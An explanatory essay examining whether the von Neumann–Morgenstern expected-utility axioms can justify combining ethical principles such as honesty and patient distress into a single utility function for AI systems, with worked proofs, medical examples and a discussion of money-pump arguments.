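# Can the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms justify combining ethical principles into one utility function?

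## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A person who follows it assigns each possible outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and chooses the option with the largest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, the rationality of choosing means to one's ends. Much of its standing comes from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. According to the theorem, anyone whose preferences among risky options satisfy four conditions (Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and Independence, known as the vNM axioms) chooses as if maximising such a total.

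Von Neumann and Morgenstern had economic choices in mind. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since carried the theorem into ethics. Their hope is that honesty, welfare, fairness and the rest can all go into one function, and that a machine can then act well by maximising it. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, makes the move openly: although its inventors explained the theorem for economic preferences, "it can also be applied to ethical preferences". Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

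1. An agent, such as an AI system, must choose among risky options that matter morally.
2. A rational moral ranking of those options obeys the vNM axioms.
3. So the ranking has a utility function: each outcome can receive a number such that better options have higher expected numbers.
4. So ethical principles can be combined in that one function.
5. So an AI system that maximises the function makes the best ethical choice on average.

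Line 3 follows mathematically from line 2, and nobody contests that step. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the ordinary, non-moral version of the argument: rational preferences obey the axioms; preferences that obey them have a utility function; that function is the agent's true utility function; therefore a rational agent ranks options by expected utility. This version has no counterpart to line 4, about merging principles, or to line 5, about doing best on average. It also needs a separate premise to get from "a function that fits the preferences" to "the agent's true utility function". A moral version would presumably need a similar premise, that the numbers track how much the moral considerations really matter.

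The wording of line 5 also comes from a source, the *VNM theorem* wiki page on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. The page summarizes the theorem by equating rational decision making with "best-average-case decision making". Hibbard likewise explains expected value as the average one would get by repeating the same scenario many times.

### A medical example and the basic terms

Suppose a medical assistant program has a patient's test results, and they are bad. The program can give the patient full disclosure, partial disclosure (the patient learns that something needs treatment, but not how serious it is) or silence. Under the honesty principle, full disclosure is best, partial disclosure is second and silence is worst. The order is reversed under the patient-distress principle, which favours whatever spares the patient distress.

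An outcome is a full description of how things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* allows this to include what the agent did and why, which matters for honesty. If one patient hears nothing because the program withheld the result, and another hears nothing because a message got lost, both know equally little. But the program hid something only in the first case, so these are two different outcomes.

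A lottery is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, whether or not it involves gambling. Suppose the program can refer the question to whichever clinician is on duty, and some clinicians would approve full disclosure while others would order silence. Referring the question is then a lottery over those two outcomes. The theorem assumes that the agent knows the probabilities and, as the forum writer Academian points out in *VNM expected utility theory* (2010), that the agent doesn't care about the source of the randomness in itself. A real medical program would have to estimate its probabilities, and the theorem doesn't provide a method for doing so.

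A moral ranking orders lotteries from morally better to morally worse. It has to cover lotteries as well as outcomes because an agent can seldom be sure which outcome its choice will produce. The two medical principles don't yet meet this standard, because each ranks only three certain outcomes. Neither yet determines whether referring the question to a clinician is better or worse than partial disclosure.

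The gap matters because of a difference between two kinds of number. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. We could represent these preferences as 3, 2 and 1, or equally well as 100, 0 and −8. Numbers used this way are ordinal, which means that only their order has meaning, so averaging them doesn't produce a meaningful result. With the first set, a coin flip between tea and milk averages 2, the same as coffee for certain. With the second set, it averages 46, well above coffee's 0, even though the person's tastes are the same.

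Cardinal numbers carry more information than ordinal ones. On the kind of cardinal scale that expected utility requires, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps between values are not. Celsius and Fahrenheit are scales of this kind. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so "twice as hot" is meaningless because the ratio depends on the scale. But both scales agree on whether one rise in temperature is bigger than another, and by what factor.

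Both medical principles rank partial disclosure between full disclosure and silence, but their orderings don't show how close it is to either. Choices under risk can show this. Imagine someone who judges by honesty alone and compares partial disclosure for certain with the clinician lottery, as the lottery's chance of full disclosure rises. If they switch to the lottery only when full disclosure is very likely, they value partial disclosure almost as much as full disclosure. If they switch while it is still unlikely, they value partial disclosure only slightly more than silence. Von Neumann used this method to derive cardinal utilities from preferences, which is why lotteries are central to the theorem.

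A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that lotteries are ranked by their expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Encyclopedia's entry illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson (1991). Jill, a physician, is treating a patient for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. If a complete cure has utility 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, then at even odds B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. So Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug available. Expected utility handles this case better than a rule of choosing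 the option most likely to be the best, which would pick B or C.

### Utility, welfare and Bentham

The word "utility" causes a lot of confusion here because it has several meanings. For Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, it concerned pleasure and pain. In the vNM sense, it is only a number that fits a ranking. Academian stresses that vNM utility describes decisions, not well-being, and that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not design it to be added up or compared across people. In moral uses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the utility of an outcome stands for something like its "choiceworthiness", the strength of the reasons for choosing it. In this sense, an outcome could have low utility because the program lied to bring it about, even though the patient might be happier not knowing.

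Utility and welfare can differ even for someone who cares only about welfare. Such a person gives higher utility to outcomes with more total welfare, but twice the welfare need not get twice the utility, since any function that rises with welfare ranks certain outcomes in the same order. The choice of function matters only under risk, where some functions make the person cautious about gambling with welfare and others don't. The economist Amartya Sen used this difference against John Harsanyi, who had tried to derive utilitarianism from vNM-style axioms. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a forum discussion, summarizes Sen's objection as being that Harsanyi had done nothing to connect vNM utility with well-being.

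Critics of AI sometimes conflate the two meanings too. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, concludes that the resulting agent is akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who judges every act by the pleasure it produces. That seems too quick, because a designer could reward the medical program for each fact it discloses and penalise it for each one it omits. The program would then maximise a number that does not measure pleasure. Roff's warning that a badly chosen reward leads to bad results is more convincing, but it concerns what goes into the function.

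The same freedom is awkward for people who want ethical guidance from the theorem. *Pinpointing Utility*, a forum post friendly to the vNM axioms, ends by leaving consequentialism, hedonism and utilitarianism "up to you". It also treats the wish to use the axioms as one more moral intuition to weigh against the others.

### Three things that "aggregating" can mean

People who talk of aggregating values into a utility function may have any of three tasks in mind.

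One is to describe a single finished ranking by numbers. Suppose an ethics committee has already ranked every lottery the medical program might face from morally worst to best, taking both honesty and distress into account. If the ranking obeys the axioms, the theorem guarantees a utility function that reproduces it. This is a representation theorem, which proves that any ranking with certain properties can be described by numbers of a certain kind. Hibbard's main justification for giving AI a utility function is of this type. He writes that any ethical system that yields complete and transitive preferences among possible human histories can be expressed by assigning numbers to those histories. That is true for any countable set of histories, but the ethical system has to produce the preferences before anyone can assign the numbers.

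Another task is to combine several principles that each rank the options differently. The medical program, as described so far, faces this task. Its honesty and distress rankings disagree about every pair of options, and it has no overall ranking to which the theorem could apply.

Hibbard's example shows how easy it is to miss the difference. A robot police officer sees a hitman aiming at a victim and must decide whether to shoot. Each man may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine outcomes, and Hibbard gives them values from 0 (both dead) to 1 (neither shot). With his probabilities, shooting has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so the robot shoots. Whatever happens to the hitman, the outcome is worth 0.8 more if the victim is unhurt than if he dies. The same difference for the hitman is worth 0.2, so the victim's life counts four times as much as the hitman's.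 Hibbard chose this ratio for illustration and did not derive it from the axioms.

The most recent statement of the claim has the same feature in a more general form. Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, cite von Neumann and Morgenstern and propose that a machine score each action *a* by a weighted sum over "ethical prescripts" such as minimising harm or promoting fairness:

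U(a) = α₁U₁(a) + α₂U₂(a) + … + αₘUₘ(a)

Each U is the action's utility by one prescript, and each α is a weight for that prescript's importance. The paper defines the optimal decision as the action with the highest expected utility. It derives the utilities from stakeholders' priorities or from empirical data, and the weights may shift with the context. Elsewhere it describes a weight as the probability of prioritising a given prescript in given circumstances. This makes the weighing look more like forecasting than it is. The probability that a pedestrian will step into the road can be checked against what pedestrians do, but it is hard to see what could show that a 0.7 probability of prioritising pedestrian safety is mistaken, other than a moral judgement that safety deserves more weight.

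*A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 forum post, argues for merging a person's values into one weighted sum, but rejects the vNM theorem as a justification. It calls the vNM theorem "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and says that the theorem gives no guidance to someone torn between their own welfare, their family's, everyone's, and the survival of civilisation. The post therefore uses a different theorem with different assumptions.

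The remaining task is to combine the views or interests of many people. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* opens with the claim that a friendly AI, one that is safe and good for humanity, would have to aggregate everyone's preferences into one utility function. Hibbard also proposes a system that combines the preferences of all humans. The algebra can look much the same for principles and people, and results from one problem are used in the other. But people, unlike principles, can bargain, consent or complain of unfair treatment.

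In the forum post *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, Phil Goetz extends expected utility theory from one agent's choices to the distribution of utility among people. Goetz reasons that an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between giving two possible future selves 5 units of utility each and giving one of them 10 and the other nothing. If this attitude is right for possible selves, it is probably right for actual people too, so a good society is one with the highest average utility, however unequal. Wei Dai replied that one of the axioms, when applied to people, implies that adding the same group to two societies can never change which is better. Anyone who cares about the gap between the best-off and the worst-off will reject this, since the newcomers may widen the gap more in one society than in the other. Goetz's conclusion therefore needs an assumption about equality that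 the theorem, which concerns one agent's risky choices, does not contain.

The vNM theorem deals with one of the three tasks, describing a finished ranking. The claim about ethical AI depends on another, combining principles, and line 4 of the argument moves from describing to combining without justification.

### Who has wanted the argument, and who has resisted it

Much of AI research developed around the idea that a rational agent maximises expected utility. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with the first formal argument for this principle and adds, "The axioms are compelling." *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) still calls their theorem the formal basis of the principle, though it studies agents for which a single number is not enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the same assumption through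 the common methods of training AI systems on human feedback, which suppose that some reward or utility function captures what people want.

The writers on friendly AI also had another motive. They expected very powerful machines and wanted to state exactly what such a machine should aim for. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes a future AI's goals as a utility function over states of affairs and argues that human values are complex and hard to specify. *Fake Utility Functions* compares reducing human morality to a simple utility function to compressing a large computer file to 10 bits. This objection applies only to simple utility functions.

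Others doubt the whole approach. On the same forum, *Against utility functions* raises the possibility that AI systems with utility functions are more dangerous than some kinds without them. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), whose subtitle advises against giving an advanced AI a utility function, would let a system judge two outcomes incommensurate, or be 70% sure that one is better. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) has an agent maximise utility only among actions that already satisfy the other ethical principles. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) built a planner for cases where moral theories conflict, such as whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. The planner keeps each theory's own way of representing the situation and compares options using a procedure from the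 philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson, which considers how a decision would look in hindsight after each possible outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the broadest case against the approach, arguing that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are morally acceptable.

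## What do the four axioms say, and what does the theorem prove?

The vNM axioms are conditions on a ranking of lotteries. For lotteries A and B, A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that A is better, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise. A guaranteed outcome also counts as a lottery, in which that outcome has probability 1. *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) states the axioms in much this way and proves the theorem in under a page.

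### The axioms one by one

*Completeness.* For any lotteries A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).

Completeness requires that for any two lotteries, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. This includes pairs that nobody will ever face. A hospital ethics committee, for example, would have to decide whether breaking one patient's confidence for certain is worse than a 3% chance of leaving another patient's infection untreated, and couldn't answer that the two are incomparable.

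*Transitivity.* If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Transitivity requires that if telling a patient bad news in person is at least as good as telling them by phone, and a phone call is at least as good as a letter, then telling them in person is at least as good as a letter. A ranking can violate this when different considerations settle different comparisons. Suppose the committee ranks a visit above a phone call because it is kinder, a phone call above a letter because it is faster, and a letter above a visit because the patient can reread it. No numbers can represent this circular ranking, because the visit's number would have to be higher than itself.

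*Continuity.* If A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is a probability p such that B ~ pA + (1 − p)C.

So if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Take Jill, the physician choosing a drug for a minor skin complaint, and let A be a complete cure, B a partial cure and C the patient's death. Continuity implies that at some risk of death, gambling on the complete cure is exactly as good as the partial cure. With the utilities from that example (100, 90 and −100), the break-even risk is 5%, because 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−100) = 90. These utilities look harmless, but they make any risk of death below 5% worth taking for the complete cure, which is alarming for a minor skin complaint. To bring the break-even risk down to one in a million, death would need a utility of about −10 million. Continuity allows that, and rules out only the view that no risk of death, however small, is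 worth taking for the complete cure.

*Independence.* For any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

Suppose the medical program must prepare its message to the patient today, but there is a 10% chance that the patient will move to another hospital before receiving it. The staff there would then tell the patient in their own way, whatever the program had prepared. Independence implies that if full disclosure is better than partial disclosure, it is still better to prepare full disclosure despite this chance, because the two plans differ only in the 90% of cases where the patient stays.

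The usual argument for this is that the possible outcomes of a lottery exclude one another. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, but a lottery between a left shoe and a right shoe never gives anyone both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that the alternatives are "mutually exclusive", so they cannot complement each other.

Independence needs both directions of its "if and only if", because the left-to-right half and the other three axioms don't guarantee a utility function. Suppose an absolutist about honesty considers just two outcomes, full disclosure and silence. The absolutist ranks guaranteed full disclosure above any lottery with some chance of silence, and considers all those lotteries equally bad, whether the chance is 1% or 100%. This ranking obeys Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and the left-to-right half of Independence, which is the only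 half that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states. Yet no utility function fits it, because full disclosure would need a higher number than silence, and then a 99% chance of full disclosure would have to beat a 1% chance. The right-to-left half excludes the ranking. The absolutist considers certain silence and an even chance of silence or full disclosure equally bad, and both contain at least a 50% chance of silence. Removing that shared part leaves silence on one side and full disclosure on the other, so the right-to-left half requires these to be equally good, but the absolutist considers full disclosure better.

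The textbook also lists a fifth condition, Reduction, under which two lotteries that lead to the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities are equally good, however many stages they have. If the program picks a clinic at random and the clinic then picks a clinician at random, only the final chances of disclosure and silence matter. Hänni doesn't need a separate axiom for this, because he defines a lottery as a set of final probabilities, so the two-stage and one-stage versions are the same object. Either way, the theory cannot represent caring about the gambling itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they could not express a "specific utility of gambling" at this level without contradiction.

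### The axiom missing from the book

Independence is now the most disputed of the four axioms, and von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated it. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) traces how this happened. In the original book, "utilities" correspond to classes of equally good lotteries, not to numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mix these classes directly, so they can refer to a 50% chance of "something this good" without specifying what the something is. That makes sense only if replacing part of a lottery with something equally good never changes how good the whole lottery is. Their set-up therefore already assumes a version of Independence.

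Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared their procedure with the measurement of physical quantities. Adding masses makes sense because we can swap one object for another of the same mass and the total stays the same. As Fishburn and Wakker point out, physicists established this by experiment, whereas experiments on risky choice have repeatedly found people violating the corresponding condition for lotteries. (People's choices don't settle what is morally better, of course, but they do show that the condition isn't a truism.)

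The omission caused years of confusion. Norman Dalkey explained it in 1949, but few people noticed. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of the Independence axiom in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952. The book's mathematics was correct, but anyone who uses the theorem in ethics has to defend Independence as a substantial claim. Fishburn and Wakker likewise think that practical methods of decision analysis can be justified only if Independence can.

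### The theorem, starting with the easy direction

The theorem is that a ranking of lotteries obeys the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that

A ≽ B if and only if the expected value of u is at least as high under A as under B.

One direction takes only a few lines. Suppose someone already ranks lotteries by expected utility, and write EU(A) for the expected utility of A. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, which gives Completeness. "At least as large as" is transitive, which gives Transitivity. For Continuity, suppose that B lies between A and C and that A is better than C. Then the required probability is

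p = (EU(B) − EU(C)) / (EU(A) − EU(C)).

(If all three are equally good, any p will do.) For Independence, the expected utility of pA + (1 − p)C is p × EU(A) + (1 − p) × EU(C). The same mixture with B in place of A has the same C term, so comparing the two mixtures reduces to comparing EU(A) with EU(B).

This direction gets less attention than the other, but it matters for ethics. Anyone who scores outcomes with a single number and ranks options by their expected score implicitly accepts all four axioms. If a moral value requires violating an axiom, we can't capture it in such a score without redescribing the outcomes.

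### Building a utility function for honesty

The other direction starts from a ranking that obeys the axioms and constructs the numbers. Hänni's proof assumes a finite number of outcomes, which is enough for the medical program. (Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved a more general version in 1953.)

We start with the honesty principle. Completeness and Transitivity let us rank the outcomes from worst (silence) to best (full disclosure). Here, full disclosure is strictly better than silence. If they were equally good, every lottery would be equally good, and we could give every outcome the number 0.

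By Continuity, some lottery between full disclosure and silence is exactly as good as partial disclosure. Suppose that, by the standard of honesty, this lottery has a 0.6 chance of full disclosure and a 0.4 chance of silence. There can be only one such lottery, because Independence implies that a higher chance of the best outcome, full disclosure, is always better. For example, we can match a lottery with a 0.7 chance of full disclosure to one with a 0.6 chance so that both give full disclosure in 60% of cases and silence in 30%. In the remaining 10%, the first gives full disclosure and the second gives silence, so the first is better.

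We define each outcome's utility as the probability we found for it, so full disclosure gets 1, partial disclosure gets 0.6 and silence gets 0.

To see why this works for other lotteries, suppose the program can refer its question to the day team or the night team. If it asks the day team, the clinician on duty has a 20% chance of ordering full disclosure, a 50% chance of ordering partial disclosure and a 30% chance of ordering silence. For the night team, the chances are 45% for full disclosure and 55% for silence. The day team is less likely to order full disclosure but also less likely to order silence, so it isn't obvious which referral is better for honesty.

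Independence lets us replace partial disclosure in the day team's lottery with the lottery that is exactly as good, a 0.6 chance of full disclosure and a 0.4 chance of silence. Partial disclosure had a 0.5 chance, so the total chance of full disclosure becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and the total chance of silence becomes 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Both teams' lotteries now contain only the best and the worst outcome, so we can compare them by their chance of the best one. That chance is 0.5 for the day team and 0.45 for the night team, so asking the day team is better.

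The 0.5 is also the day team's expected utility, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5. When we replace every outcome in any lottery with its equivalent mixture of best and worst, the total chance of the best outcome is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility, which is the lottery's expected utility. Ranking lotteries by that chance is therefore the same as ranking them by expected utility, which completes the proof.

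The same method works for the patient-distress principle, with silence as the best outcome and full disclosure as the worst. Suppose that, by this standard, partial disclosure is exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of silence and a 0.4 chance of full disclosure. This gives the following utilities.

| Option | Utility for honesty | Utility for patient distress |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 1 | 0 |
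| Partial disclosure | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Silence | 0 | 1 |
| Asking the day team | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Asking the night team | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The two principles disagree about every pair of certain outcomes, but they agree that asking the day team is better than asking the night team. We couldn't have known that they agree on this from their rankings of certain outcomes alone.

Both 0.6s come from someone's judgment. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists, but someone has to judge what it is. That one number then determines the honesty ranking of the infinitely many lotteries over the three outcomes, with no further judgment needed.

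Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected readers to wonder how so much could follow from so little, and to ask, "Have we not shown too much?" They answered that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains why this doesn't make the theorem circular or mean that every agent maximises expected utility by definition. The method uses the expected utility principle backwards, to infer utilities from a ranking, and the inference can fail. Someone might rank partial disclosure between silence and full disclosure, yet find no mixture of silence and full disclosure exactly as good as partial disclosure. The method would then produce no number for partial disclosure. The axioms are the conditions under which the method always succeeds.

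### Which statements about the numbers mean anything

The choice of 0 and 1 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. Suppose the program could also lie and tell the patient that the results are fine. By the standard of honesty, this lie is worse than silence. Suppose also that silence is exactly as good as an even chance of full disclosure or the lie. If full disclosure stays at 1 and silence at 0, the lie must have utility −1, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. We could instead set the lie, now the worst outcome, to 0 and keep full disclosure at 1. Silence would then get 0.5 and partial disclosure 0.8, with no change in anyone's preferences.

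Each new number here is half the old one plus 0.5. This is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every utility by a positive number a and adds a constant c. Each lottery's expected utility then changes from EU to a × EU + c, so the ranking stays the same.

No other changes are possible. To prove this, suppose that u and v are both utility functions for the same ranking, in which the best outcome b is better than the worst outcome w. Any outcome x is exactly as good as some lottery with a chance p of b and a chance 1 − p of w. Since u represents the ranking, u(x) = p × u(b) + (1 − p) × u(w), and so

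p = (u(x) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

The same equation holds with v in place of u. The p is the same in both, because it comes from the ranking and not from the numbers. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for v(x) gives

v(x) = a × u(x) + c, where a = (v(b) − v(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)) and c = v(w) − a × u(w).

Since b is better than w under both functions, a is positive.

A statement about utilities is therefore meaningful only if it stays true under every such transformation. "Partial disclosure is better than silence" is meaningful. So is "the step from silence to partial disclosure is one and a half times the step from partial to full disclosure," since the steps are 0.6 and 0.4 on the original scale and 0.3 and 0.2 on the new one. "Silence has no moral value" is not meaningful, because we can put the zero anywhere. Neither is "full disclosure is five-thirds as good as partial disclosure,"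 because the ratio changes when we add the lie to the scale.

We also can't compare utilities across the table's columns. Partial disclosure has a utility of 0.6 in both, but each column has its own arbitrary zero and unit. We could multiply all the honesty utilities by ten without changing honesty's ranking, so we can't conclude from the matching numbers that partial disclosure is equally good by both principles.

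### From taste to moral betterness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote about preferences, but the proof works equally well whether ≽ means "the agent likes it at least as much" or "it is morally at least as good". The theorem also doesn't require the agent to calculate anything. Hänni calls satisfying the axioms a purely behavioural condition, which an agent can meet without being built like a utility maximiser or even having a concept of utility. A doctor who has never assigned numbers to outcomes could have a moral ranking that obeys the axioms.

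The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral decisions goes further and presents expected utility theory as an account of which options are permissible. It uses different axioms, about choices from a set of options. If partial disclosure is permissible when the program could also choose full disclosure or silence, it must remain permissible when silence is no longer available. If full and partial disclosure are both permissible when they are the only options, adding silence must leave both permissible or make both impermissible. Permissibility may depend only on the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and an impermissible choice must stay impermissible if the probabilities change very slightly. The counterpart of Independence is the "sure thing principle". If the program ought to disclose supposing that the patient's sister already knows, and also supposing that she doesn't,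 then it ought to disclose, provided that it has no influence on whether she knows.

Given axioms like these and some technical assumptions, there is a utility function such that the permissible options are exactly those with the highest expected utility. The Encyclopedia's entry stresses that this is a mathematical claim about the structure of permissibility. A moral theory can satisfy it without mentioning utilities.

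Most people think that giving a kidney to a stranger is better than keeping it, but that keeping it is permissible. This view is hard to reconcile with the permissibility reading, on which any two permissible options must tie for the highest expected utility. The Encyclopedia's entry accepts that the theory seems unable to accommodate acts that go beyond duty in an interesting way. The betterness reading avoids this problem because it ranks giving the kidney higher without settling whether anyone has to do it. But on that reading, the theorem can't determine what an agent should do without the further premise that one must always choose the best option available.

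Some ethical outlooks may also lack the required kind of ranking. Hänni finds it unclear whether deontology, the ethics of duties and prohibitions, corresponds to any set of rational preferences over ways the world could be.

### What the theorem leaves open

The axioms put almost no limits on which outcomes are good. If a ranking obeys them, so does the reverse ranking, whose utility function is the original with a minus sign in front. For example, reversing honesty's ranking gives a principle of concealment, which ranks silence best and full disclosure worst, and is as consistent as honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) accordingly treats the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate.

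Utility functions don't represent the reasons for a ranking either. One clinic might rank full disclosure highest because patients have a right to know, and another because it fears lawsuits. If they rank every lottery alike, they have the same utility functions. Their different reasons could matter a great deal in a new kind of case, but no one could predict that from the old utilities.

The utilities also don't show how good an outcome is on any independent measure. An outcome's utility for honesty can differ from how honest it is, just as utility can differ from welfare. If partial disclosure conveys five of the ten facts in a full report, it is halfway between the extremes by that count, yet its utility for honesty is 0.6. Perhaps the first five facts matter more than the last five, or perhaps honesty calls for some caution under risk. The theorem doesn't establish which explanation is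 right, and philosophers dispute whether there is any measure of goodness beyond the utilities.

The theorem shows what follows if a ranking obeys the axioms, but it doesn't show that a moral ranking should obey them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted each axiom to have an "immediate intuitive meaning" so that readers could judge directly whether it was appropriate.

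## Why should moral choices obey the axioms?

The theorem applies only to rankings that satisfy its axioms, so someone whose moral ranking violates Independence hasn't made a mathematical mistake. Anyone who thinks the ranking is wrong needs some other reason. Defenders have argued that the axioms are plausible in themselves and that a clever trader could take money from anyone who violates them.

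### Are the axioms plausible in themselves?

Grilo (2025), in *Maximising expected utility follows from self-evident premises?*, calls all four axioms self-evident. Grilo defends Completeness on the grounds that reality forces people to choose, and that anyone who donates to one charity over another implies that it is at least as good. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that having to choose doesn't settle whether it is rational to prefer one option, to prefer the other, to be exactly indifferent, or none of these. That seems right, since an ethics committee that must fund exactly one project could toss a coin without believing that the projects are equally good.

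Forced choices can also mislead people who study them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the preference data used to align AI systems generally come from people who had to pick one of two alternatives and couldn't say that the two were incomparable. This can make a fully rational person appear only partly rational. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who considered Completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. The paper drops this axiom and represents a ranking by a family of utility functions instead of one.

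Independence has a better direct defence. A chance that a choice will make no difference is no reason to choose differently, as in the case of the patient who may move to another hospital. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a forum post, treats Independence as part of steering the future in a consistent direction, for instance towards saving as many lives as possible. It treats Continuity, however, as unnecessary for a coherent plan.

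In the discussion of Grilo's post, Michael St. Jules had some sympathy for rejecting every axiom except perhaps Transitivity. People's intuitions about the axioms evidently differ, and calling an axiom self-evident won't persuade someone who rejects it on moral grounds. Money-pump arguments are meant to resolve this disagreement.

### A money pump for circular rankings

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together are certain to leave the agent worse off. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a job candidate in 1955 who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it offers more prestige for only slightly less money, and prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But the candidate also prefers the assistant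 professorship to the full professorship, because it pays so much more. A corrupt dean offers three swaps at $20 each, first from the full professorship to the assistant professorship, then to the associate professorship, and then back to the full professorship. The candidate accepts each swap and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

The ethics committee's circular ranking of a visit, a phone call and a letter can be treated in the same way. Such a ranking can come from a seemingly harmless way of combining principles, such as comparing the options two at a time on three standards and preferring whichever does better on at least two of them.

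| Standard | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Visit | Phone call | Letter |
| Speed | Phone call | Letter | Visit |
| How much the patient remembers | Letter | Visit | Phone call |

A visit beats a phone call on kindness and memory, a phone call beats a letter on kindness and speed, and a letter beats a visit on speed and memory. Each standard ranks the three options consistently, but ranking them by a majority of the standards produces a cycle. Gustafsson credits an example of this kind to May (1954).

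The dean's scheme works only on someone who treats each offer as the last. Rabinowicz says the exploiter should be a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent does. So suppose the candidate knows all three offers in advance. They can see that trading for the associate professorship would lead back to the full professorship, so they stop at the assistant professorship. They have paid $20 for a contract they prefer to the original, so by their own standards they have lost nothing.

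*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* presents a pump that works even on people who look ahead. In the version that Gustafsson gives in his book, the dean would announce these offers:

1. Pay $20 to keep the full professorship, and there will be no more offers.
2. Otherwise, swap it for the associate professorship, free of charge.
3. Otherwise, swap it for the assistant professorship, free of charge.

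Someone who refuses every offer keeps the full professorship and pays nothing. But the candidate knows that they would accept the assistant professorship if the dean offered it. When the dean offers the associate professorship, the candidate is therefore really choosing between associate and assistant, and would take associate. So at the start, they are really choosing between paying $20 for the full professorship and ending up with the associate one. They pay the $20, even though they could have kept the full professorship for free. If small changes in money don't alter their preferences, a longer series of offers can cost them over $1 million.

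*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, another forum post, objects that an agent could look at the whole series of choices and plan accordingly. The candidate could, for example, resolve to refuse every offer. But to carry out this plan, they would have to turn down the assistant professorship at the end even though they prefer it to what they have, and Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's overall preference. If the resolution changes that preference, the ranking is no longer circular. Either way, the candidate avoids the money pump only by ceasing to act on the circular ranking.

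### A money pump for incomparable options

Suppose a hospital has a bereavement counsellor for 11 hours a week and could replace this service with an interpreter, who would help patients with little English understand what they are consenting to. The ethics committee considers neither service better, but it doesn't consider them exactly equal either. If they were equal, cutting the counsellor to 10 hours would make the interpreter the better option, and the committee doesn't think it would. Eleven hours of counselling (A+) is better than 10 hours (A), but the interpreter (B) is incomparable to both.

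No utility function fits this ranking, because it would have to assign B the same number as both A and A+, but assign A+ a higher number than A. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same point with pizza toppings.

Suppose a trader offers the interpreter in exchange for the 11 hours. The committee doesn't consider this worse, so it may accept. The trader then offers 10 hours of counselling in exchange for the interpreter, and again the committee may accept. If it accepts both trades, the hospital loses an hour of counselling a week and gains nothing. Thornley (2023) attributes this money pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang in *There are no coherence theorems*.

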